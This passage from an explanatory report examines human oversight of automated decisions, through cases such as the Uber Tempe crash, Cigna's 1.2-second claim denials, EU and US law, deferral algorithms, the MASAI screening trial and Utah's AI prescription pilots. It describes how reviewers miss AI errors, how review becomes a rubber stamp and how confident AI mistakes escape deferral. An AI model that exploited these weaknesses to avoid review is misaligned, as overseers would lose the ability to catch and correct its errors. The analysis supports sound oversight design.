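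On this account, a person can be present without having meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote earlier work's example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Control also doesn't always require a person to approve each case. They discuss the legal scholar Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by planning its use properly, even if nobody approves the individual attack. Others insist that a person must decide shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but doubt that commanders yet understand such weapons well enough.

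The theory does not specify whose reasons a system should track or how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. The theory is therefore more useful for finding the responsible people than for judging what they did.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

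One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room lacked a direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

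Rules can also assign blame in advance. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly, for certification, if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can formally have failed. Similarly, when a software company tells users to double-check everything an agent produces, any error that gets through looks like the user's failure to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* finds such advice throughout the industry, but finds the means to follow it "virtually absent".

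Elish draws on a few famous accidents, and she writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning. Operators are therefore not always blamed, especially if investigators establish early what the operators could see and do.

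### The driver and the company in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, which made her a human on the loop in this report's terms.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross its path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such situations, in case of a false alarm,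 and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, so it was left to Vasquez to respond to the emergency.

The backup driver of the autonomous Uber had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

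Uber had removed or neglected several other protections. It disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid radar interference, although Volvo's simulations suggest that the braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. Five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the drivers. The company had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

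| | Rafaela Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's finding | Her distraction was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment and oversight of drivers contributed |
| Criminal case | A charge of negligent homicide, then a guilty plea to endangerment | No charges |
| Outcome | Three years of supervised probation | A settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Changes afterwards | | Two people per car, live monitoring of drivers, automatic braking switched back on |

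In March 2019, a county prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019). The NTSB does not assign blame, so its finding of "probable cause" is not a legal verdict either. When the NTSB presented its findings, its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019).

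Elish, writing before the final NTSB report, thought the Vasquez case showed signs of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could see the road, had enough time, knew how to drive the car and was free to brake, so some blame seems fair. A prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". But the NTSB found that people are very bad at watching for failures in reliable automation, and that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. It was foreseeable that a lone driver on a familiar route would stop paying attention.

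Vasquez therefore had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests, but much less than the company. A fair division of blame would have included both. In practice, Vasquez took most of the blame, while Uber did most of the work of putting things right. Criminal law may have made a fairer division difficult, because it is easier to show that one driver was looking at a phone than that a company's many separate decisions add up to a crime.

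### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In Tempe, the safety driver could have prevented the harm by paying attention. The doctors who approved claim denials for the American health insurer Cigna had almost no chance to find mistakes, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. A computer flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

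At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would be about 40 hours' work. Spending two minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 30 doctors full time for those two months.

The savings depended on skipping the review. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay such claims than to review and refuse them. The doctors signed the denials to meet a formal requirement, but the people who wrote the list effectively decided which claims to refuse.

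PXDX was a fairly simple matching program that did not learn. Its designers knew exactly what it would do, so Matthias's gap does not explain the case. Tracing also works well here. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor, nurse or similar professional reviewed the PXDX claims. Another former official said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. These people understood the system far better than a patient could have from a letter with a doctor's signature. The doctors also bear some blame, because they knew they were signing without reading.

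One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test Cigna called "not medically necessary". The test had shown a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overruled Cigna, which then paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If, for illustration, 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of those patients appealed and all won, 28,500 wrong denials would still stand.

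Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that everyone gains if health care costs less. His argument may justify using the list, but not telling patients that a doctor had judged their case.

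Patients filed a class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PXDX, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe their case as a challenge to mass denials "without meaningful medical review".

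In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the suit continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, which the plaintiffs were allowed to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs could not sue over PXDX. Patients evidently find it hard to prove which process rejected their claim, since the letter carries a doctor's name either way.

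A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated August 12 left two named plaintiffs in the case. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses would testify jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The parties were still gathering evidence, so the court had not yet decided whether the reviews broke the law.

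### Answering for decisions one never saw

If the people who designed PXDX are more responsible than the doctors who signed, perhaps somebody can be answerable without anyone approving each case. A shop has to pay refunds that its staff wrongly refuse, even though its owner never saw the claims. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, commanders authorise a weapon's use within limits without necessarily approving each shot.

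British financial regulation makes named senior managers responsible for specific areas of a bank's business. Since 2016, regulators have been able to penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager does not have to approve individual transactions, but does have to know how the area works and keep it under control.

To be blamed fairly, such a manager must meet the same conditions, but for the system as a whole. A named executive at the refund shop would need to know the AI's error rate and where errors cluster, and would need time to investigate complaints, enough competence to understand the tests, and the power to switch the AI off. An executive can meet these conditions much more easily than a clerk with 400 claims a day. The executive can also change the rule that produced the mistake, whereas the clerk can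 only correct the claim at hand.

A company could still turn the executive into another crumple zone by appointing a "head of responsible AI" who takes the blame for a profitable product but can't stop it. Responsibility can also be shared among so many people that no one is held responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the Minab strike, for example, people seem to have missed several chances to correct an outdated database entry, and each person involved could blame someone else. A named executive helps with this only if the role covers every step in the chain.

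Naming an accountable executive also doesn't help a customer who wants somebody to consider their own case. Van Terheyden complained that someone with no knowledge of him had second-guessed his doctor. A manager can take full responsibility for a 2% error rate without looking at any individual's circumstances. If people are entitled to have their circumstances considered, the organisation has to provide a person to do it, at least when they ask.

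### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes close to creating such an entitlement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A refused mortgage is significant enough to qualify, but a $60 refund is probably too minor.

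A company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on everything, according to 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities. The authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the clerk only rubber-stamps it, the law still treats the decision as solely automated, and the company must give the person affected the same safeguards as if the clerk were not there.

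On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way to avoid responsibility for an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have owed the applicant the full protection against automated decisions, because a person at the bank formally made the decision.

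The ruling places responsibility with whoever holds the real authority, but it sets no threshold for how strongly a bank must rely on the score. A bank's rate of agreement with the score cannot show how strongly it relied on it, just as a 97% approval rate could not show whether Claude Code's users read its requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it clearer that companies may automate decisions needed for a contract, even where a person could have made them.

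The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's job more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and essential public services. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies, rather than individual overseers, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

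The Act addresses three of the four conditions for fair blame: knowledge, competence and the power to refuse. It requires "support" for overseers but sets no minimum time, although time was what Cigna's doctors most obviously lacked. An amendment postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) writes that most global companies now have until December 2027, and complains that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

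### Britain and the American states

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a company cannot avoid these duties by adding a token approver.

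This allows AI-led decisions, with human review for people who ask for it. That is quicker and more honest than requiring approval from people who don't read the cases. But if people ask as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to appeal, a person will review only one in 20 wrong decisions, unless the company also checks a sample itself.

Several American states have taken the opposite approach for health insurance. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a Senate committee report that linked AI-based claims software to a surge in refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed and competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to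 review such denials personally and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

These laws restrict denials but let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it, and it also gives doctors fewer cases to read. But California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna used PXDX, so a stronger rule may not help much without enforcement. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which come under federal law.

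| Rule | When a person must be involved | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, if a company automates a significant decision under a contract or with consent | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Applies from December 2027 |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act | On request, after a significant automated decision | In force since February 2026 |
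| California's SB 1120 | Before a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona's law on claim denials | Before a health insurer issues such a denial | In force since July 2026 |

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits much of the evidence on reviewers' accuracy, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

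Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public would then be able to examine the plan and approve or reject it. This would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution that chose the system.

Cigna is a private company, but it illustrates Green's point. The states required a doctor's review, so Cigna had doctors sign the denials, and the signatures made the results of a matching program look like medical opinions. Without the requirement, Cigna would presumably have sent an automatic letter, which patients might have been quicker to challenge. But the requirement also allowed regulators to question the system and gave patients grounds to sue, even though Cigna had evaded it.

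Others would keep the duty of oversight but make it more demanding. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, object that responsibility now falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to design better approvals and employers to train people to recognise their own fatigue. McClune argues that companies penalise people who override the system, and wants companies to accept some cost at the start to save more later. Even then, human reviewers may leave the work to AI. McClune cites a report that several contractors paid to grade OpenAI's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

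Rules could require evidence on each condition for fair blame. Logs can record how long a reviewer spent on a case and whether they opened the file, but not whether they thought about it. Personnel records can show whether reviewers who often refuse lose pay or promotion. At Cigna, doctors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, which would be an obvious warning sign.

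The most direct test is to plant errors. An insurer could take 14 denials that independent doctors have found to be wrong and mix them into a reviewer's ordinary work. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% or lower has less than a 5% chance of catching all 14, so a perfect score would be good evidence of a higher rate. The insurer would also need to count the correct denials the reviewer overturned, since someone who overturns every denial would catch all 14. The extra cases would add very little work for a doctor who signs 60,000 denials a month.

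Such a test would narrow the disagreement. If reviewers pass, Green's first criticism does not apply to that system. If they fail, a regulator could forbid the company from saying that a person reviewed the decisions, so the reviewer's signature would no longer lend them authority. After a failure, those who favour stricter duties would still want to redesign the review and test it again, while Green would first ask whether the institution should use the algorithm at all.

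## Which decisions should wait for a human?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error has limited time, and most of an AI's decisions don't justify a review. An organisation therefore has to choose which decisions to hold for a human. Some must be held by law, such as denials of care in California. For the rest, the choice depends on how much loss a review would prevent and how much it would cost.

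### What an approval saves and costs

An approval gate prevents a loss only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices. In return, the organisation pays for the reviewer's time, for the delay, and for the good decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Holding a decision is worthwhile if

(1 − *a*)*cL* > *r* + *w* + *afV*.

As before, *a* is the chance that the AI is right, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-overturn rate. *L* is the loss from an error that takes effect, *V* is the loss from a wrong overturn, *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *w* is the loss from the wait.

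Suppose the shop's AI has a 2% chance of being wrong about a $40 refund, and the clerk catches half of its errors. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $40, or 40 cents, while two minutes of the clerk's time cost $1. Even a clerk who caught every error would save only 80 cents. The shop should therefore let the AI pay without review, even before counting the delay and the correct decisions the clerk would overturn by mistake.

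Suppose the AI is about to pay a supplier $50,000, with a 1% chance of error and the same catch rate. Review saves $250 on average. A 20-minute wait at $2 a minute costs $40, and ten minutes of the clerk's time costs $5. If the clerk also blocks 2% of valid payments, at $500 each, that costs about $10 more. The total is $55, so the payment should wait for the clerk. The costs would equal the saving only if the payment waited nearly two hours.

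The answer depends heavily on the catch rate. If the clerk did only as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, review would save $68 and barely cover its costs. At the 5% that testers managed after 50 or more requests, review would save $25, less than it costs. An organisation that assumes a catch rate without measuring it can easily require human review for the wrong decisions.

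The decision also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. If the bank can usually recover a wrong payment, so that an error costs $10,000 on average instead of $50,000, review saves only $50, and the shop would do slightly better to pay at once and check afterwards.

The chance of error is hardest to estimate for the decisions that matter most, because there are few of them. A shop that has made 50 large payments without a mistake can't rule out an error rate of 5%, at which review would save $1,250 per payment. Reviewing a new kind of decision also shows how often the AI is wrong, a benefit the formula leaves out. This can justify holding the first few hundred cases for review even if each review costs more than it saves.

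The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. Cigna saved money when it wrongly refused a claim, so a calculation that included only Cigna's losses would never have justified a proper review. The patient's loss belongs in *L* too. And because the formula uses averages, a loss that would bankrupt the shop or kill someone should count for more than its size multiplied by its probability.

### Choosing cases for a busy reviewer

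Human review may be worthwhile for each of a hundred cases even when there isn't enough time to review them all. It then makes sense to start with the cases where review saves the most per minute. In this example, the shop has grown into a large retailer with one reviewer, who catches half of the AI's errors. The table leaves out the effects of delay and of the reviewer overturning correct decisions.

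| Decision | Chance of error | Cases per hour | Saving per review | Minutes per review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 payment | 1% | 1 | $250 | 10 | $25 |
| $2,000 refund | 3% | 4 | $30 | 5 | $6 |
| Unusual $60 claim | 30% | 6 | $9 | 3 | $3 |
| Ordinary $40 refund | 2% | 100 | $0.40 | 2 | $0.20 |

If the retailer limits review work to 70% of the reviewer's time, the reviewer has 42 minutes for it in each hour. The payment takes 10 minutes and the large refunds take 20, which leaves 12 minutes for four of the six unusual claims. The AI decides the other two and all the ordinary refunds.

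Another minute of review would save the retailer $3 and cost 50 cents, so it should pay for more review. But it should not hire anyone to review ordinary refunds, because that would save only 20 cents a minute.

Ranking decisions by total saving would give worse results. A contract that takes three hours to check and saves $300 would rank above an unusual claim, but it saves only $1.67 a minute. In the same three hours, the reviewer could check 60 unusual claims and save $540.

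Stopping well short of 100% makes sense because waits lengthen sharply near that point, and each extra case delays the ones behind it. When the refund clerk from the earlier examples receives 15 claims an hour, one more claim waits four minutes for its decision and adds a total of about four minutes to other customers' waits. At 27 claims an hour, it waits 20 minutes and adds a total of about three hours to other customers' waits. So a claim that is only just worth reviewing on a quiet morning may not be worth reviewing on a busy one.

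### Letting the AI decide when to ask

With deferral, the AI itself decides which cases to hand to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published a rule for this in 1970. The machine should reject a character and leave it to a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If handing over a claim costs the shop $1 and an error costs $40, *t* is 0.025, and the AI should keep only the claims it is at least 97.5% sure of.

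Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever the AI passes a case to a person, however well that person would handle it. Suppose the AI is 70% sure about a claim with a blurred photograph, and the clerk gets only 60% of such claims right. The rule passes the claim to the clerk, who is more likely to get it wrong than the AI. If the AI is 98% sure about another claim, the rule leaves the decision to the AI, even if a clerk who can ring the warehouse would be right nearly every time.

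In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed training the AI to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account, an approach called learning to defer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a training method that, given enough data, approaches the most accurate division of cases between the AI and the person. Under that division, the AI hands a case to the person when the person is more likely to get it right.

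Getting the training data is a practical obstacle. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most of these methods learn their rule in advance, from labelled cases and records of an expert's past decisions. The refund shop would need records of how well its clerk handled thousands of claims of every kind, including kinds the AI now handles, and would need new records if the clerk left.

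These methods can also overload the person. A rule based only on accuracy might send the clerk 60 claims an hour. Alves and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each expert a limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) goes further and models the queue, so that the penalty for asking a person depends on how many cases are already waiting. The same doubtful claim might go to the clerk at ten o'clock, when nothing is waiting, and to the AI at eleven, when the queue is long. That may be efficient, but a customer whose claim the AI refused at eleven could fairly object.

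*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the person's accuracy as changing with the number of cases they have already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on that number. The count goes up by one whenever a case goes to the person and stays the same while the AI decides, so the model leaves out the recovery that real reviewers presumably get from a break.

Refining the queue doesn't help when the AI is confident and wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the AI made 300 of its 500 errors on unusual claims and 200 on ordinary ones. If it passed on all the unusual claims and only those, 40% of its errors would still never reach the clerk. A new kind of fraud could be worse. If forged delivery records fool the AI completely, it will be confident about all the claims that rely on them and won't pass any to the clerk.

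The system may not learn from such mistakes either. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer*, the AI receives the right answer only for cases it passes to a human. If it handles every forged record itself, it gets no feedback showing that it judges them wrongly.

Fixed triggers for human review can catch some of an AI's confident mistakes because they apply whether or not the AI is unsure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such triggers in a framework that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared for Australia's industry department. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions. A person would review any action that is irreversible, has a high impact, reaches outside the organisation or is of a new kind, as well as any that the AI is unsure about. For example, an AI that confidently misjudged a $50,000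 payment could not make it without a person's review.

### One radiologist or two?

The best evidence for sorting cases by risk comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI could decide which scans need only one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its effect on workload and detection.

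The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had instructions to read the scan before switching on the marks. The radiologists, not the AI, decided whether to call a woman back for tests.

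Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this procedure or to the usual two readers. They then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

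| | AI chose one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Compared with the usual procedure, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found one cancer for every 181 readings, up from one for every 419.

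The result for interval cancers is weaker. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It did not show that the AI reduces interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore either have appeared after the follow-up ended, in which case finding them early may help, or never have caused harm. The higher share of cancers found by screening doesn't distinguish between the two, because harmless and dangerous cancers raise it equally.

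Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early growths that raise the most concern about needless treatment. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

These results look much better than those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions. Part of the difference may be that the Swedish AI mainly decided how much attention each scan received, so if it scored a scan too low, one radiologist still read it instead of two. The Swedish radiologists also overruled the AI when they disagreed with it. They were instructed to call back women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false, and they called back only 38.9% of them.

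But the trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the sorting, the scores or the marks led radiologists to the extra cancers. It used one AI product, one make of scanner and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. It also didn't test the next step under the cost rule, letting the AI clear the lowest-risk scans with no human reader. That would save far more time, but if the AI wrongly scored a cancer as low-risk, no one would notice until the woman fell ill or came back for her next screening.

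### Loosening control in stages

Unlike MASAI, which kept its rule fixed for the whole trial, a pilot in Utah starts with full human approval and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. The pilot uses an app from Nolla Health, a company in New York, in which an AI prescribes acne treatment after a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company calls this the first pilot authorised by an American state in which AI issues initial prescriptions.

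| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

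The pilot starts with a human in the loop, then moves to after-the-fact review of all cases, and finally of a sample. To move to the next stage, it needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, which include 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events. The announcement came on October 5, 2026, so the third stage can't begin before late December.

Acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong cream seldom does lasting harm and a patient can wait a day for approval. The early stages are worthwhile mostly because they measure how well the AI performs.

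A run of 100 patients without a serious reaction is only rough evidence that the AI's prescriptions are safe. If they caused a serious reaction in one patient in 200, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Even 500 patients without one would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. The target for agreement between physicians and the AI has a different weakness, because physicians who see the AI's prescription may approve it without much thought. Requiring two physicians makes this less likely, and including a few deliberately wrong prescriptions among those they review would show whether it happens.

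The third stage could miss problems too. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were unsafe, a random 10% sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the unsafe prescriptions that the sample misses, but only after the patient has had the side effect.

The state has limited the risk in other ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI causes. That liability gives Nolla a reason to prevent such harm. The agreement also states that the permission is not an endorsement.

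An earlier pilot in the state has a similar design. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review by physicians for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians generally agreed with the AI in its first five months. But the sample was small, and these physicians worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

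The pilot was still in its first phase when those results appeared, so a staged plan can hold an AI back for months. It could also leave an AI with too little oversight if the stages only ever loosen. A company that updates its model after the 500th patient has, in some respects, a new prescriber, and the first 500 cases are then weaker evidence of how it will perform. The safest plan would return to an earlier stage after a major update or a run of errors.

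### Fewer approvals, better informed

An organisation that holds decisions for human review also has to keep that review effective. One option is for the reviewer to approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code's users reject a much larger share of plans than of commands, but nobody appears to have planted the same error in a plan and in a series of steps to compare how often reviewers catch it.

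Software can check some details that a plan leaves out. If the clerk approves a $60 refund to the card used for the order, a few lines of code can stop any payment with a different amount or card and send it back to the clerk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automatic checks like this for properties that can be checked without judgement.

Reviewers also do better with information the AI did not use, as the radiologists did with a patient's clinical history. They can also record their own view before they see the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* supports this step with earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, and notes that auditors can then compare the recorded view with the final decision. The Swedish radiologists similarly read each scan before turning on the marks, but they had already seen the risk score, and the trial did not test this step separately.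 Forming a view first takes time, so the shop might reserve it for the $50,000 payments.

### Slowing the AI to the reviewer's pace

Agents can produce work faster than people can examine it, a failure that Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. They warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a specific error gets through. They propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed that limit, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

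For the refund clerk, the limit might be 21 claims an hour. If agents produce 30, the extra nine stay with the agents. Customers wait as long as they would in the clerk's queue, but the clerk is under less pressure to speed up, and the manager can see from the delay that the agents are producing too much.

Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each one stays open and how often the reviewer overrules the AI. These measures could help spot reviewers who keep up by reading less. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a fall in review time with no change in the approval rate is a warning sign. It is not proof, since reviewers also get faster with practice.

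The evidence for workload limits is indirect. Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, and basic queue arithmetic explains why a full schedule causes delay. But Reid and colleagues recommend their controls without giving results from a trial. An organisation could run a trial fairly easily by capping the load of half its reviewers, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

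### Planted errors, audits and reserved cases

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in the cases they review. Anthropic's experiment showed that planted errors can reveal a low catch rate that would not be visible from the approval rate. Reid and colleagues suggest either inventing bad cases or taking real past cases and having someone examine them with plenty of time. If that examination finds 20 bad payments in a month's work and the reviewers stopped eight of them at the time, their catch rate was 40%.

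When a reviewer misses a planted case, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a break, a change of task or more training. It also warns that the results could become a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. For example, a clerk who notices that all planted claims come from new customers will read those carefully and skim the rest.

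Planting bad cases regularly might also improve attention by making them less rare. The developer in the earlier example had reason to read carefully only if more than one request in 700 was dangerous. If the employer plants one in 100 and missing one has consequences, the developer has that reason again. This is plausible, but Anthropic planted only one command per tester, so its experiment can't show whether the practice works over months.

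Random audits measure the AI's accuracy, including on cases that no reviewer would otherwise see. They are well suited to catching confident errors because they select cases regardless of how sure the AI was. If the shop audits 300 of the 9,000 claims that its AI paid alone and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At $1 per claim, the audit costs $300, compared with $9,000 for checking every claim. Audits also supply right answers for cases that the AI kept, which can be used to correct the rule for deferral.

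Audits often miss rare disasters. If three of the 9,000 claims are part of a serious fraud, a sample of 300 will miss all three about 90% of the time. The shop also needs to check cases that look suspicious, such as those with a complaint or an unusual amount. It should count those cases separately, since including them would make the AI's error rate look worse than it is.

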